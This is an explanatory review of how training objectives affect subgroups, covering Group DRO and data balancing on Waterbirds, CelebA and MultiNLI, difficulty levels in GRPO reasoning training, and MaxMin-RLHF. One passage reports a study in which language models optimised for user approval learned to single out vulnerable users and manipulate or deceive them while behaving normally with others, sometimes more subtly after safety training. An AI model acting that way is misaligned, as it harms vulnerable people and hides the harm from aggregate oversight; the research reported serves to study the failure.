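Researchers can compare the trained model with its starting point to see whether a subgroup gained at all, and with a model trained on another objective to see how much the choice of the mean helped or hurt that subgroup. A weak subgroup could gain 5 points when the mean is optimised and still be worse off than under another objective that would have given it 20.

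### Group DRO on small groups

Sagawa and colleagues compared the objectives on classifiers, using data in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a small group. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Water birds usually appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences relate, and pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions.

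The experiments compared networks trained on the mean loss with the same networks trained using Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. Standard settings let a network fit its training data almost perfectly. A strong penalty on large parameters, or stopping the training early, prevents this. The table gives accuracy on new data, in per cent.

| Setting | Data set | Mean objective: average | Mean objective: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
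|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

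With standard settings, both objectives reached at least 99% on the training examples of every group, so Group DRO had almost nothing left to correct. The small groups then did badly on new data under either objective. (Waterbirds is a partial exception, with a 17-point advantage for Group DRO that Sagawa and colleagues don't discuss.)

Once regularisation stopped the networks from fitting every training image, the training objective determined which groups had the most errors. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network trained to optimise the mean classified 97.6% of all training images correctly, but only 35.7% of those in its worst group. If that group is the 56 water birds on land, its errors lowered the average by only 0.75 points. Group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst group correctly in training, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

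On CelebA with early stopping, the worst group gained 63 points but the average fell by 2.8, so an algorithm that maximises the mean would never make this trade-off. Blond men are about 0.9% of the images, so if they were the worst group both times, their gain added only half a point to the average, while the other groups lost about 3.4 points on average.

Even under Group DRO, small groups did worse on new data than in training. On Waterbirds the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. The correction C/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the group, makes training concentrate on small groups. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points with almost no loss in average accuracy. C needs tuning, because when it was too large, the small groups improved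 at the expense of the large ones.

### Simple reweighting often does as well

Group DRO adjusts its weights throughout training. A developer could instead sample every group equally often, or discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods on the same three data sets and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They tried up to 50 combinations of settings per method and ran each one five times.

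| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean objective | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding examples | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that dataset, discarding examples averages 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%. On Waterbirds, discarding left 224 of the 4,795 images, and the network trained on them had the best result. Sagawa and colleagues had also found MultiNLI to be the exception, since equal sampling scored slightly below the plain mean objective there.

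In the top row, training on the mean reached 79.7% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, compared with only 47.8% for the same objective in the widest search by Sagawa and colleagues. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched over more settings, including the batch size, and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points under the mean objective and 14.9 under Group DRO. Replacing the mean objective with Group DRO gained only 7 points. So a developer who trains on the mean and selects the final model by worst-group accuracy may do better than one who trains with Group DRO and selects by average accuracy. The first approach requires group labels only in the validation set, which is smaller than the training set.

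When the groups aren't known in advance, an algorithm can look for them. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) trained a second network to sort examples into groups so that the worst group's loss was as high as possible, while training the classifier to lower that loss. Performance on known weak groups was 8% higher on average than with earlier methods of discovering groups. People who inspected the groups also found shortcuts that nobody had described, such as treating antonyms as a sign of contradiction.

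### The group that does worst may be the wrong one to reweight

All these methods require a list of groups, and the obvious choice is the groups that do badly. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice can fail completely.

The study trained 306 models on four purpose-built data sets with the same structure. In the chest X-ray version, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs. In the training images, the presence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other, so a model can use it as a shortcut. In the test images, pacemaker and diagnosis are unrelated. Optimising the mean gave an overall score of 0.66 on the test set and 0.90 on data resembling the training set, where accuracy differed by almost 12 points between the sexes. Most developers who saw that gap would rebalance the data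 by sex.

The next table shows accuracy for the two values of the attribute that stands in for sex, under several choices of groups. The results are averaged over Group DRO and equal sampling.

| Groups used in training | Lower of the two accuracies | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean objective) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Sex | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Shortcut and label combined | 0.779 | 0.032 |
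| Shortcut, label and sex combined | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Balancing by sex was no better for the weaker sex than balancing by random groups. Grouping by shortcut and label helped more than grouping by sex, by 0.085 on average and by up to 0.21. The differences between the top three rows are within the noise. But grouping by sex lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments and made no difference in another 4.

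Reweighting the two sexes doesn't stop the shortcut from working, because the pacemaker still matches the diagnosis in at least 80% of the images whatever weights a developer chooses. Weighting the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis equally lowers the match to 50%, so the shortcut no longer helps. Across the data sets, the closer a grouping could bring the training mix to the test mix, the better the model did, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97.

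Alloula and colleagues based this structure on a real case, in which a chest X-ray model did better for one sex and balancing the data by sex didn't help. Later work traced the difference to chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men and women. In their own experiments, Alloula and colleagues had planted the cause themselves, so they knew what to group by, which developers usually don't. The result still shows that the groups in the evaluation need not be the groups in the training objective, so it is sensible to report results by sex and train on a different grouping.

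Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference. Grouping by shortcut and label still did better than the mean objective when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, although the advantage shrank.

### Reinforcement learning on easy, medium and hard problems

For reasoning models, the subgroups are usually levels of difficulty, measured by how often the model succeeds, so a problem can change group during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 school mathematics problems through a GRPO run, with 32 attempts per problem at each check. The ranking from easy to hard stayed fairly stable, but many problems moved in and out of any given difficulty band, so the "medium" problems at the end of a run are partly different from those at the start.

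The simplest experiment trains on one difficulty level at a time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) did this with two mathematics models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, sorting problems by the results of eight attempts. Medium problems helped most, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and problems the model had failed in all eight attempts helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full data set, which also included the hard ones.

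To see why, the researchers trained on a single problem at a time, using ten problems from each level. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems, while the effect of training on a hard one ranged from strong improvement to severe damage. In one case, the model correctly answered a geometry problem that takes several steps with just the number 40. GRPO strongly reinforces such lucky answers. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1.0 for each right answer in an evenly split group. None of the trained models solved any of the hard test problems, even after training on a hard problem.

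Dropping hard problems doesn't always help, though. In *Table-r1* (2025), which used questions about tables, training on a random mix of all levels reached 76.5%, and training on only easy and medium problems reached 75.5%. The difference is small, and the paper defined difficulty differently. Its "medium" questions were those for which another model wrote a program that ran but gave a wrong answer. Li, Chen and Lu found that progressing from medium to somewhat harder problems raised test accuracy from 64.5% to 65.9%, and that going one band further lowered it to 64.1%. With three runs per condition, I would trust the direction of these changes more than their exact sizes.

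*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) changed how GRPO divides credit among the pieces of an answer, then grouped the test problems into bins by how often plain GRPO solved them. In the two middle bins, accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points for both models tested. Accuracy barely changed on problems that plain GRPO solved more than 75% of the time, and rose by about 2 points on those it never solved.

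This is roughly what the S-shaped curve predicts for an even improvement. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.5 on every problem, a problem at 50% gains 12 points, one at 90% gains 4 and one at 1% gains less than 1. So very uneven gains can come from a single common factor. Two details weaken the result. Some problems land in the bottom bin because GRPO scored low on them by chance, and almost any second method would do better on those. Some of the GRPO baselines also produced very short answers, and avoiding that fault may account for part of the improvement.

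### Training on problems the model already solves

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all its sampled answers are right. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on mathematics problems that the starting model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, then evaluated on eight benchmarks. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

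| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with wrong answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 19.6 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.1 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| MATH-500 | 67.2 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Minerva (university-level problems) | 23.9 | 25.7 | 26.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 15.0 | 16.1 | 18.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.9 | 31.3 | 40.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.4 | 28.0 | 33.2 |
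| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.0 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| Average | 35.8 | 38.7 | 41.2 |

The model still learned something under plain GRPO, presumably because it can get a problem right eight times but fail it at other times. At a true success rate of 95%, a third of new groups of eight answers contain at least one error. The average score rose by 3 points, but only because of the two AIME contests, and scores on the other six benchmarks fell on average. GPQA Diamond fell by 7.6 points, a difference of 15 answers out of 198, which could be partly chance.

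Yang and colleagues then asked the model to write deliberately wrong solutions and put two of them into each group of eight. The six right answers each got an advantage of +0.58, and the two wrong ones each got −1.73. With this change, the model's scores on all eight benchmarks ended higher than they started, and a smaller model improved on seven of the eight.

In one control, they added two imaginary zeros to the list of rewards, which gave the right answers a positive advantage without showing the model any wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter model's average fell to 32.9, below its starting score. Putting saturated prompts back into the average did harm when done alone, so the benefit seems to have come from the contrast with a plausible mistake.

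### Does reweighting by difficulty raise the mean too?

In the classifier experiments, raising the worst group's score usually lowered the average by a point or more. Reinforcement learning may avoid this drop, because the plain method spends much of its training on prompts from which the model learns nothing.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied Group DRO to this setting in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They sorted prompts into bins by recent success and tested two methods separately. One gives more weight to bins with a high loss, and the other allocates more of a fixed total of attempts to prompts whose results vary most. Both improved on GRPO by a relative 9% to 13% on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

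The measure was pass@8, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts, which already gives more weight to gains on hard problems. Raising a problem's success rate per attempt from 10% to 11% increases pass@8 by almost 4 points, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06 points. So the improvement could come mostly from hard problems that the model now solves occasionally, with little change in how often its first attempt is right.

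Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, report a similar average gain, 11.3%, from what looks like the opposite change. Working on questions about images, they thought that GRPO gives extreme prompts too much weight because it divides by each prompt's own standard deviation. They instead grouped prompts by visual complexity and by the model's confidence, and used a shared standard deviation within each group.

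Both methods raised the mean, although one puts more emphasis on prompts with high losses and the other puts less on prompts at both extremes. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ. But neither is enough to show that weak groups need more weight, since the mean could also rise if all the gains went to the middle.

### Human feedback and minorities

When models are trained on human feedback, the subgroups are groups of people. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained language models for two simulated groups of unequal size with different preferences. In the smaller experiment, the majority wanted film reviews with a positive tone and the minority wanted concise ones. Training with a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices produced text that suited the majority. Their alternative fits a separate reward model for each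 group and maximises the reward of whichever group is worse off.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised win rates over the usual method by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, without hurting the majority. That is a better trade-off than Group DRO achieved with its classifiers. A plausible reason is that the groups' preferences were compatible, because a review can be both positive and short. If one group had wanted long reviews and the other short ones, no single review could have pleased both.

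Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a failure that worst-group training wouldn't catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language models to maximise approval from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and advice on personal decisions. Some users were vulnerable, meaning they rewarded manipulative or harmful answers. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving normally with the rest.

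If approval among the vulnerable 2% rose from 50% to 90%, average approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points. That incentive is tiny, but no loss of approval from other users offset it, because the model could treat the vulnerable users differently from everyone else. As with the GPT-4o update, splitting the approval ratings by group wouldn't have revealed the harm, and worst-group training wouldn't have corrected it, because the harmed users' approval goes up. Williams and colleagues also tried further safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers. Both helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

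### When training on the mean lifted every group

Many training runs improve every subgroup. Chang and colleagues report scores on nine benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and for models trained from it with reinforcement learning. Their own model, trained with GRPO on mathematics alone, beat the starting model on all nine, including three that aren't about mathematics. Four systems from other groups also beat it on all nine. Improvement on every benchmark suggests that a single problem had been lowering all the scores.

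The base model scored 18.2% on ARC-C and 11.1% on GPQA, and after GRPO it scored 82.3% and 40.4%. Both are multiple-choice tests with four options, where guessing gives about 25%, so the base model was probably failing to finish or to state its answer in a readable form. Learning to finish and answer readably on mathematics problems helps on other tests too.

*VERIFY-RL* (2026) reports gains at all five levels of difficulty from a method that breaks problems into smaller ones whose answers a program can check. The easiest level started at 88% to 94% and had little room to rise. The largest gains were at the hardest level, where accuracy rose from between 32% and 48% to around 70%. But the models already solved these problems a third to a half of the time, which is where GRPO gets the most signal. In the one-problem experiments, accuracy on the hard test problems started near zero and stayed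 there.

So optimising the mean seems to lift every group when the groups share an obstacle that training can remove, the weak groups succeed often enough to produce a signal, and the model doesn't have to give up one group's right answers to get another's. Training can also remove the shared obstacle partway through. In Chang and colleagues' table, a version of the same model that first learned to imitate worked solutions already scored 75.2% on ARC-C. Adding reinforcement learning raised its mathematics average from 44.1% to 48.2%, while its scores on all three other benchmarks fell, with MMLU-Pro down 5 points.
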